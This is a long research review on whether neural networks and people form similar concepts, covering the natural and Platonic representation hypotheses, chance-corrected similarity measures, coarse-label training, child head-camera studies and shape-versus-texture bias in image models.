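A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that convergence requires only one of these conditions, that the systems interact with mostly the same environment. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts for us once our abilities had grown enough. On this view, different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. The defender said that systems with different goals or limits should also converge if they acquire general-purpose abilities, and that it would count against the hypothesis if they didn't. A system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but it might need exponentially more computing power or data.

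Other commenters noted that deaf and blind people still master the concepts everyone else has. They also brought up a version of the pixel game in which both programs play on one board, so each would need the other's categories to predict its moves.

The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it seems. If the pixels start out random and independent, no part of the board contains information about any other part, so the only natural latent is a constant. The theory therefore predicts no shared abstraction on such a board, and "top half" comes entirely from the scoring. Bulgaria and laptops, by contrast, have a great deal of structure to find. But the appeal to general ability makes the claim hard to test, because whenever two systems fail to converge, a defender can say that one of them was not able enough. Testing the claim would require measuring ability without looking at the concepts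 a system uses. The author similarly complains that people readily accept each counterexample but then don't treat it as evidence.

Many human categories look more like "top half" than like temperature. The concept of a cup, for example, depends a lot on thirst and the shape of our hands. A very able machine that had to predict people would still learn this concept, just as each program on the shared board learns its opponent's categories, but it would learn it from us, as part of its environment.

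### Sharks, dolphins and apples

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, offers a less ambitious explanation based on an analogy with biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but look alike because both need to move through water quickly and efficiently. Squid live in the same water but have a completely different shape because they have no backbone. The essay argues that learners likewise converge on an abstraction when they have similar data, similar pressures and few good solutions to choose from, but that the result may depend on a feature other learners lack.

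Everything that computes is under pressure to save resources. Describing an apple atom by atom would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but its position, momentum and a few other quantities are usually enough. The essay therefore predicts that any visiting aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and an approximate notion of an object. If they lived at roughly our scale, they would probably also have categories like ours for solid objects, liquids, containers and paths. It predicts concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only in aliens who had studied the Earth or trained on human data.

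Ordinary image classifiers recognise apples much as people do, but a barely noticeable change to the pixels can make them label an apple a toaster. The essay describes classifiers that had to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. Changes that fooled these classifiers also made sense to people. For example, turning an elephant into a dinosaur required making it green and adding spikes. The human-like category therefore depended on a specific constraint that most classifiers don't have.

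One commenter objected that the contrast with natural abstractions is unclear. If the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to save resources, nearly every learner is under them, so convergent abstractions are the same as natural ones. The two hypotheses differ in how much else the learners must share. Another commenter raised the older difficulty that a cluster exists only relative to a choice of dimensions, since colours that are close together in one standard colour space are often far apart in another. Someone replied that information theory avoids this choice. That is correct about latent variables, which stay the same under any reversible change of coordinates. But for the same reason, information theory doesn't determine which things are similar, which was the question the ugly duckling theorem raised.

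### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The most often cited evidence comes from comparing networks with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They claimed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one learned from pictures and another from text.

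The test used 1,024 images with captions. A vision network processed each image, and a language model processed only its caption. The more capable the language model, the more each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two networks. Suppose the vision network places a photograph of a lighthouse near a photograph of a harbour, and a language model that has never processed an image places their captions close together. The natural explanation is that lighthouses and harbours tend to occur together in the world.

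In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They found that two features of large networks raise similarity scores even if the networks have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that compares two networks' tables of dot products, includes each item's product with itself. In a very wide network, the patterns for different items can be almost unrelated, so these self-products dominate the table. Any two such tables look alike, whatever the networks have learned. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average score when each image is paired with a random caption:

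average CKA by chance = √(Dᴬ × Dᴮ) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of items, and each D is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its patterns vary. The equivalent for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, and it doesn't depend on the network at all. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the chance scores are:

| Effective dimension of both networks | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance |
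|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The other feature is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 144. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations are no more similar.

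Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They match the images with the wrong captions at random, using the same mismatch for every layer, and record the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and find the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose that a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the large pair is no longer ahead.

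The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, which makes sense because that measure's chance level is very low and is the same for every model. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, which holds that networks converge on which items are near each other. They found the same pattern when they compared video with text.

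### What survived, and how much of it there is

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They added a measure that is global but ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and they counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also grew with ability after correction. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the trend flattened. They concluded that networks converge on relations at every scale and much less on distances.

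Shi and colleagues replied that the new measure is less global than it looks. The shortest set of links connecting all the items always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind.

They also questioned the correction itself. The threshold for the highest score follows whichever layers have the highest chance level, and these need not be the layers where the networks really match. Within four families of language models, they measured how consistently CKA rose with size, where 1 means that a larger model always scored higher:

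| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers instead, halfway through the network or at the end, correcting for chance didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their explanation is incomplete, since correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, which they had not predicted. Two of the families contain only three sizes of model, too few to establish any trend. But the results do show that the disappearance of the CKA trend doesn't prove that global convergence is absent.

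The neighbour trend is also less secure than it first appeared. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values in the networks' activity before comparing the networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the BLOOMZ models, the trend in neighbour overlap halfway through the network reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

These figures describe how agreement changes with size, but the amount of agreement is small. With 256 images, vision and language models typically shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 3.9% by chance. With 16,384 images they shared 0.85%, about fourteen times the chance level. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues took such a drop to mean that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of it to the finer distinctions that the measure tests in a larger collection. Among 256 images, the ten nearest to a lighthouse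 may include any building by the sea, but among 16,384 they may all be lighthouses. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, the overlap stayed roughly stable. On either account, the models agree about broad groupings, and a disagreement over whether a paper cone belongs with the cups would hardly affect the overlap.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their model, which is another case of predicate weighting, each object has a short list of attributes that is the same for all networks, but each network gives those attributes its own weights. Objects that share many attributes end up close together under a wide range of weights, while the exact distances vary. The paper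 also reports that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The mismatch seemed to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the mismatch. More data did bring these learners together, as one would hope from Blackwell and Dubins, but the data they shared was human text.

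### Agreement without learning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and measured the CKA between every pair. They then repeated the measurement on untrained copies, whose weights were still random, a check that most earlier comparisons lacked. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones.

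Usama and Chang report no correction for chance in their main results, and width may have inflated both scores. Width can't explain the whole difference, because neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). With five neighbours and 800 problems, the chance level is about 0.006. The untrained models had learned nothing from the world, so their agreement must come from the problems and the networks' shared design. Usama and Chang emphasise the design, and argue that training makes models diverge from a very similar starting point.

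A high score between two trained language models is therefore poor evidence that learning from the same world made them similar. This is less of a problem when comparing images with captions. Two untrained language models that process the same sentence receive nearly the same input, but a photograph of a lighthouse and the word "lighthouse" have nothing in common on the surface, so some learning is presumably needed to connect them.

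Another of their results counts against the idea that networks agree because they are getting closer to the truth. The models' representations were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

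Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a philosophical objection to the Platonic reading. Suppose a network enters the same state whenever it processes a picture of a dog, and also when it processes one of a dimly lit horse. The state might represent dogs, with an occasional mistake, or it might represent dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses, with no mistakes. Finding a second network with the same pattern of similarities would not settle which. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. They accept that the evidence could support a more modest claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

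### Were the networks ever independent?

Agreement between two thermometers is good evidence about the temperature unless both came from the same faulty batch. The networks in these studies have a great deal in common besides the world. The language models are all transformers, a design that dominates current AI, and they all learned by predicting human text. The vision models that Gröger and colleagues compared are transformers as well. They come from five families, which differ in how much people contributed to their training:

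| Vision family | What training rewards | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | filling in hidden parts of a picture | choice of pictures |
| DINOv2 | giving similar representations to different views of one picture | choice of pictures |
| ImageNet-21K | naming the category | choice of pictures, category labels |
| CLIP | matching pictures with captions | choice of pictures, captions |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | matching captions, then naming the category | choice of pictures, captions, category labels |

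CLIP was trained on captions, so language directly helped it agree with a language model. MAE and DINOv2 had no captions or labels, so their agreement is more informative. But people photograph what interests them and write about the same things. Lighthouses, for example, are common in both partly because people like them. People also chose the test images and wrote their captions. None of these networks learned from images that nobody selected, such as footage from a camera on a drifting buoy, so the studies can't separate the effect of a shared world from the effect of a shared human record of it.

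Shi and colleagues used much simpler learners, which let them control what was shared. One was a linear autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from the list. If the compression step stretches the list in one direction, the reconstruction step can undo it, so networks with different distances between their compressed inputs can perform equally well. Separately trained copies shared a design, an objective and a data source. Without any further constraint, none of 48 pairs matched within the preset limits on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. Adding a shared bias towards small weights, through a common penalty called weight decay, made the copies agree reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards.

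That result doesn't carry over fully to more realistic networks. All 96 pairs of image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures without the penalty agreed about neighbours, although the researchers had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable.

In another experiment, agreement depended mostly on the amount of data. Pairs of learners with different objectives learned which of 256 items tended to occur together in a small artificial world. The researchers then checked whether both learners in a pair ranked the distances between eight of the items in exactly the same order. No pair did with up to 270 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did with 17 billion. The distances themselves still differed after a trillion examples, because each objective converted the same co-occurrence facts into distances by a different formula.

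## What makes a trained network's categories human-like?

Networks can group things in similar ways to one another and still differ from people. To find out what makes their groupings more human-like, researchers compare networks that differ in architecture, size, training objective, data or labels, and check which differences affect how closely the networks match human judgements.

### Architecture, size and objective

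*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested a large and varied set of image networks on the THINGS odd-one-out test. Many of these had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks that were better at naming ImageNet photographs agreed with people hardly any more often (the correlation was 0.10). The format of the test doesn't explain this, because the better classifiers did score higher when the researchers made triplets whose correct answers came from the official groupings of another image collection.

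The networks differed in many ways, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared smaller groups of networks that differed in only one way. Networks with different architectures but the same objective agreed with people about equally well, although some were much better classifiers. When the architecture was the same but the objectives differed, agreement with people was quite different. The number of adjustable weights made no difference. The same pattern appeared in two other sets of judgements, made by people who arranged images on a screen with similar ones close together.

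The training objective also mattered for networks that learned without labels. Many of these are trained to give similar representations to altered copies of one photograph, such as two different crops. Some are also trained to give different photographs dissimilar representations. These networks agreed with people more, even though the others were better at classifying ImageNet photographs.

Networks trained on captions, or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, did better too, but this was only clear after the researchers fitted a linear mixture of each network's units to human answers. These networks then matched 60% to 61.5% of people's choices, compared with 64% for a model built directly from human answers and a noise ceiling of 67%. The caption-trained networks reached similar scores although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler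 and colleagues doubted that larger collections would close the gap. The benefit of captions should be treated with caution, because fitted comparisons often wrongly favoured the caption-trained CLIP in Avitan and Golan's simulations. The effect of the training objective is more secure because it appeared without any fitting.

Adding human choices to the training data doesn't always make a network's categories more human-like. The designers of EcoSet, another image collection, chose 565 categories that are concrete and common in everyday language, hoping to make networks see more as people do. But networks trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet.

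*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes a more tightly controlled test of the training objective, comparing two groups of networks with the same architecture, training photographs and random seeds. One group learned to assign category labels, and the other learned from a language model's representations. The language-trained group matched people's similarity judgements better. This is probably because a category label is either right or wrong, so training on labels doesn't reward a network for placing mugs closer to teacups than to wolves. A language model's representations already place mugs closer to teacups, because people write about the two in similar ways.

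### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, asked how detailed a network's labels need to be. They made much coarser labels for the ImageNet photographs in four steps:

1. An already trained network, the source, turns each photograph into a list of numbers.
2. A standard calculation finds the direction in which these lists vary most, the first principal component, and gives each photograph a score along it.
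3. Photographs that score above the median form one class, and the rest form another.
4. The second principal component, the direction with the most remaining variation, splits the photographs again, which makes four classes. The third makes eight.

For example, suppose a lion scores 4 on the first component and 1 on the second, an apple 2 and −1, a hammer −2 and −1, and a lorry −4 and 1. Both medians are zero. The first split separates the lion and the apple from the hammer and the lorry, and the second puts each of the four in its own class. When the source was CLIP, the first component did separate natural things from manufactured ones, and the second separated big cats from fruit on branches.

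Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random starting weights to predict only these classes, and trained identical networks on the same photographs with the original 1,000 labels. A choice among eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a choice among 1,000. They scored every network with representational similarity analysis, without fitting any weights to human answers. They used human judgements of 370 objects to choose which layer of each network to compare, but calculated the scores from the other 1,484 objects.

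The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people's similarity judgements better than the 1,000-class network did. It scored better for 82% of the objects and in all ten broad groups of objects, with the largest gain for living things and the smallest for body parts and clothing. It also scored higher than every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large network that learned without labels. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the differences from the pretrained networks were statistically significant.

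Eight classes were also enough to match or exceed 1,000-class training in agreement with activity in the higher visual areas of eight people and two macaques. The results were similar for three more modern architectures, which supports the earlier finding that architecture matters little for human-like categories. (It may matter more for the early stages of vision. In the macaques' primary visual cortex, the best match was a network that had learned nothing.)

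Muttenthaler and colleagues found an advantage for larger and more varied training sets, but Mehta and Bonner's networks needed very little data. Mehta and Bonner trained some on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the full training set. With coarse classes, these networks agreed with people's similarity judgements better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

Mehta and Bonner also defined classes without CLIP, by combining three distinctions that matter in human vision: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold in a hand or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories by these distinctions, and the researchers corrected its answers. The network trained on the resulting eight classes matched people's similarity judgements slightly less well than the one trained on CLIP-derived classes, but better than the 1,000-class network.

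| Source of the classes | What people contributed to the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | photographs, captions | closer to people's similarity judgements than 1,000-class training |
| AlexNet, an older image classifier | photographs, category labels | closer to people's similarity judgements than 1,000-class training |
| DINOv3 | photographs | closer than 1,000-class training with eight classes or more, but not with two or four |
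| WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy | the hierarchy | closer than 1,000-class training with ten classes or more |
| three handcrafted distinctions | the distinctions | closer than 1,000-class training with eight classes |
| raw pixels | photographs | further from brain activity than an untrained network |

In the most important control, shown in the last row, Mehta and Bonner shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and applied the same splitting procedure directly to the pixel values. This produced classes based on low-level features such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched activity in the higher visual areas of both people and macaques less well than an untrained network with random weights.

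Every row used the same photographs, but where they vary most depends on how one describes them. This is another case of predicate weighting. Pixel values give a lot of weight to brightness, while CLIP's representations give a lot to whether something is natural or manufactured. The photographs alone therefore did not determine a human-like division, which required either a source that already weighted their properties suitably or a person who chose the distinctions by hand.

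DINOv3 is the best evidence that the suitable weighting doesn't have to come from human labels, because its training used neither labels nor captions. People still took and selected the photographs it learned from. The new networks also learned from ImageNet, whose makers collected photographs to fill 1,000 categories that people had already named. Even the 1% sample contained ten photographs from each category.

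The similarity scores also somewhat favour coarse training. The THINGS judgements mainly capture broad divisions such as animals, food and vehicles, which a network trained on eight broad classes separates well. The network could still group the paper cone with the milk jugs with hardly any effect on its score. The result for 82% of objects doesn't remove this worry, because each object's score depends on its similarity to all the others, most of which belong to different broad groups. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising finer categories requires further learning.

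The 1,000-class network may have contained much of the same information as the coarse networks but weighted it less suitably. When Mehta and Bonner let a linear formula reweight each network's features to predict people's brain activity, the coarse networks lost their clear lead. Those with eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those with 32 matched it. On this reading, coarse labels mainly taught the networks which differences to emphasise.

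### Models that learn from language

Language models learn from text in which people constantly use their own categories, so it would be surprising if the models had none of them. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects from language models and from multimodal models, which process images as well as text. According to Ramidi and Scharp's *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old.

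The models' judgements yielded 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as being related to animals. Human judgements had also yielded 66, but the match is weak evidence of similarity because the number depends partly on the amount of data. Better evidence is that objects clustered in similar ways, and that the models' dimensions corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

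Two models are too few to show which ingredient made the difference. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 models with 100 million to 42 billion adjustable weights. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 of the THINGS objects, in the form "Which item is most similar to a banjo: a lion or a car?" They used each model's answers to build a map of the objects in 30 dimensions. They then rotated, shifted and resized the whole map to fit one made from human judgements, and measured how much of the human map it explained. These adjustments can do far less to create a match than fitting a million weights can.

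The strongest predictor of agreement with people was instruction tuning, which means further training on examples of requests and good responses. Larger models also agreed with people more (a correlation of 0.45), as did models trained on more text (0.33). But when the researchers controlled for the other factors, model size and the amount of training text no longer helped explain agreement, while instruction tuning, the width of a model's layers and the length of text it could process at once still did. Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor when the researchers used 213 emotion words instead of objects.

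A few developers had released copies of their models from several stages of training. Agreement with people rose after the models were trained to imitate sample answers and after they were trained to produce the preferred answer from a pair. Training that rewarded answers a computer could check, as in mathematics, had less effect. This would be expected if models pick up human biases from human examples and preferences, but the researchers had too few models for a systematic comparison.

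However, a model without instruction tuning may have similar concepts and just be bad at answering questions. Across the 77 models, agreement with people correlated strongly (0.68) with scores on a separate test of instruction following. FastText, a much smaller and simpler system that can't answer questions at all, gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on how people use the word in text. Studdiford and colleagues compared these lists directly with the human map and found notably high agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by contrast, agreed with people less than some open models that did much worse on standard tests of ability. Ordinary text therefore seems to contain a good deal of the human similarity structure, and instruction tuning may help partly by letting a model express it.

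Studdiford and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They compared 77 models instead of training one model in different ways, so developers who used instruction tuning may also have made other choices that helped.

The evidence on whether language models benefit from training on images is mixed. In the 77 models, this training had no effect by itself and predicted slightly lower agreement once the researchers accounted for other ingredients, but few of the models had it. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which compared how people and two OpenAI models rated 4,442 words, was more favourable. Both models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as emotion, and less close on those involving the senses or movement. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and the improvement was associated with GPT-4's training on images.

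The two studies' results may differ because they tested different things. Someone who has only read about lions and banjos can tell that a banjo is more like a guitar than a lion, but text contains much less about how things look and feel. The study of rock photographs by Sanders and colleagues suggests that combining images and language helps with at least one visual property, the difference between red and green. On that property, the correlation with the human map was only 0.01 for a network trained to classify images and 0.09 for a version of CLIP, while three models that could discuss images in words reached 0.41, 0.52 and 0.75. All of them had processed the same coloured photographs, so the classifier had the colour information in its input, but its training objective did little to preserve it because colour often doesn't help to name an object.

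### Learning from one child's view

SAYCam, a collection of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children, lets researchers train networks on data closer to a child's experience than a million captioned photographs. In an early study of this kind, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), networks learned representations that supported accurate categorisation but didn't strictly correspond to abstract categories.

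Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained separate networks on the video from each child, between 137 and 194 hours in each case. The networks received no labels and no sound. Orhan and Lake then tested them on nine tasks, such as naming objects and places, and compared them with a network that had learned from all of ImageNet, also without using its labels:

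| Training data | Average score, as a share of the ImageNet network's |
|---|---|
| one child's video | 65–70% |
| 10% of ImageNet | 70% |
| 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras | 66% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 75% |
| none (random weights) | 19% |

Broad categories such as dogs, birds, vehicles and food formed clusters in the networks' representations. For a photograph of an elephant, the nearest neighbours included dogs, primates and other mammals. In an untrained network, the nearest neighbours of a photograph mostly had similar colours. But the child-trained networks were more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet network, and one placed a thatched roof near rolls of hay, which have a similar texture.

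Orhan and Lake conclude that strong biases, such as an innate ability to separate objects from their surroundings, may be unnecessary. By "strong" they mean biases about particular subjects, such as objects, people or places. Their networks still had some general biases, including a tendency to build complex features out of simple ones and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. These are much weaker than the biases some psychologists attribute to babies, so the result is good evidence against the claim that rough visual categories need an inborn list of kinds.

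Some stronger preferences may have entered through the training method. Methods like these often crop an image or change its colours and reward the network for giving the altered copies similar representations. A network that has to treat a red cup and its recoloured copy alike will learn to give colour less weight. Engineers choose alterations that leave an object's category the same, so their choices give the network some information about which properties matter for being a cup, even without the label "cup".

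The tests also used human categories. For one test, researchers took the correct answers mainly from a video-transcript field recording the "object being looked at" (*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, 2025). For many of the tasks, Orhan and Lake trained a simple classifier on human labels to read the answer from the network's representations. As with other fitted comparisons, a good score on these tasks therefore shows only that human categories are easy to extract from the representations.

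In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added words to the training data. They used 61 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of 37,500 utterances directed at the child. They trained one network for images and another for language. Training brought the representations of a video frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and pushed mismatched pairs apart.

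Vong and colleagues tested the system by giving it a word and four images, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On frames from the child's own video, it chose the correct image 61.6% of the time. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. When they shuffled the transcripts so that words no longer matched the frames, the system's score fell to 26.7%. The system had therefore learned from how speech matched what was in view, not just from the images and words separately.

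The harder test used photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background, which looked very different from the training video. The system scored 34.7% and chose correctly more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 kinds. CLIP scored 99.4%, though it had learned from images of this sort. This test is more informative about shared concepts because it measures whether the system can apply words like "spoon" to objects from outside the child's home. It could to some extent, after training on about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

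Neither study put a child and a network through the same lesson. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* did this with 24 children aged five to seven and an image network trained from 20 different random starting points. Both saw six pairs of invented objects and had to learn a new category, such as "modi", defined by shape, surface pattern or size. When the objects in a pair were closely matched and only one pair had labels, the average scores were:

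| Defining feature | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 100% | 53% |
| pattern | 100% | 68% |
| size | 69% | 91% |

Shape was easy for the children and size was hard, while the reverse was true for the networks. More labels didn't remove the difference. When all six pairs were labelled but less closely matched, the children scored 48% on size, about chance, and the networks scored 100%. On shape, the children scored 90% and the networks 60%.

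This is the clearest case in which nearly the same examples led to different generalisations, but the children had years of earlier experience. By the age of five, a child has learned many words for things that share a shape, such as "cup" and "spoon", and few nouns that depend only on size, so the children's preference could come from that experience as well as from their brains. The study cites earlier work in which simple networks acquired a preference for shape from three or four examples, so experience can produce such a preference. The training also differed slightly. When a pair had no labels, children only heard "Look at these!", while the network's training signal included whether the two objects belonged to the same category.

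### How much human input was left?

All of these experiments left some human preferences in the training:

| Experiment | Human input that remained in training |
|---|---|
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | photographs that people framed and selected; category labels or captions for many networks |
| *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* | selected photographs; category labels or a language model's representations |
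| Mehta and Bonner, classes from DINOv3 | photographs that people framed and collected by category |
| Mehta and Bonner, handcrafted classes | the same photographs; three distinctions that people chose |
| Du and colleagues | human text; images for the multimodal models |
| Studdiford and colleagues | human text; sample answers and preferences for many models |
| Orhan and Lake | a camera that a child pointed; objects and rooms that people made |
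| Vong and colleagues | a camera that a child pointed; adults' speech; transcripts |
| *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* | drawings that varied in features the experimenters chose; labels |

A child wearing a head camera turns towards faces, picks up toys and holds them in the middle of the view, so the child has already separated interesting things from the rest before a network trains on the video. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that their results concern what a network can learn from a visual stream that a child has partly structured. Their networks did about as well on video from adults, and slightly better on YouTube clips, so it doesn't seem to matter much who holds or wears the camera, though a person did in every case.

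Ramidi and Scharp raise the same concern about AI systems in general. If text, photographs and brain recordings all have a similar structure, that might be because they all come from people who live on Earth, rather than because the structure belongs to meaning itself.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by placing cameras at random positions and angles in homes, streets and woods. A network would learn from the footage by predicting what comes next, with no labels, captions or altered copies. Researchers could then use Mehta and Bonner's procedure to split the footage into eight classes, train a new network on those classes, and compare its similarity structure with people's without fitting any weights. They would repeat everything with footage from cameras that a person had aimed in the same places. If both networks matched people equally well, human attention would be unnecessary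 for that level of agreement. If only the network trained on the aimed footage matched people well, the preference for human categories would have come from how the person aimed the camera.

In every experiment in the table, a person had aimed the camera. The DINOv3-derived classes came from training without labels or captions, but on photographs that people had selected. Orhan and Lake replaced selected photographs with video from a camera that a child aimed.

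Random cameras would still film kitchens full of cups, and cups resemble one another partly because manufacturers make them for human hands and mouths. Any learner in a kitchen could observe that resemblance, so it is a fact about the world rather than a bias in the learner. Using a camera on a drifting buoy would remove the resemblance from the data as well, but it would be unfair to test a network on cups if it had never encountered one. Researchers would have to test it on things it had encountered, such as birds, boats and clouds.

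## Where do human and machine categories still come apart?

A network can label almost every ordinary photograph correctly and still classify unusual pictures in ways no person would. To find such differences, researchers have to make pictures in which the properties people rely on conflict with the ones the network relies on.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made texture conflict with shape by using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. A cat, for example, could have the skin of an elephant. They tested four convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. All four had learned from ImageNet and had correctly named the original cat and patch of elephant skin. The researchers also showed people each mixed picture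 for 0.3 seconds and had them choose one of 16 categories. They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

The result is usually given as a shape bias, which leaves out answers that match neither category:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 96%, compared with 17% to 43% for the four networks. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had 22%, so it usually labelled pictures like the cat by texture ("elephant") rather than shape.

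The networks could classify most ImageNet photographs without learning shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch network's score fell to 10% when they trained and tested it on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, with no change to its architecture. It also handled most kinds of distortion absent from its training data better than a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs, though not blurring.

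Later models are closer to people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports the figure for ViT-22B, a very large image network.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| people | 96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22% |
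| CLIP, a large version | about 60% |
| vision-language models from 2023–24 | 53–74% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |

Gavrikov and colleagues add that classifiers built from image generators had already reached human levels. They also found that rewording the question could move a model's shape bias anywhere from 49% to 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. Its image representations therefore contained both shape and texture cues, and the wording changed how much each one counted. These models are all several generations old. More recently, *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network that acquired a bias towards edges from another model and moved close to human results on the same test.

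### How much does the texture test show?

The contrast between 22% and 96% is less clear than it looks, because shape bias doesn't measure how often a network recognises either shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This matters because the mixed pictures are hard to recognise. When CNNs trained on ImageNet could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People also struggled with the textures. Their agreement about what a picture showed, corrected for chance, was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

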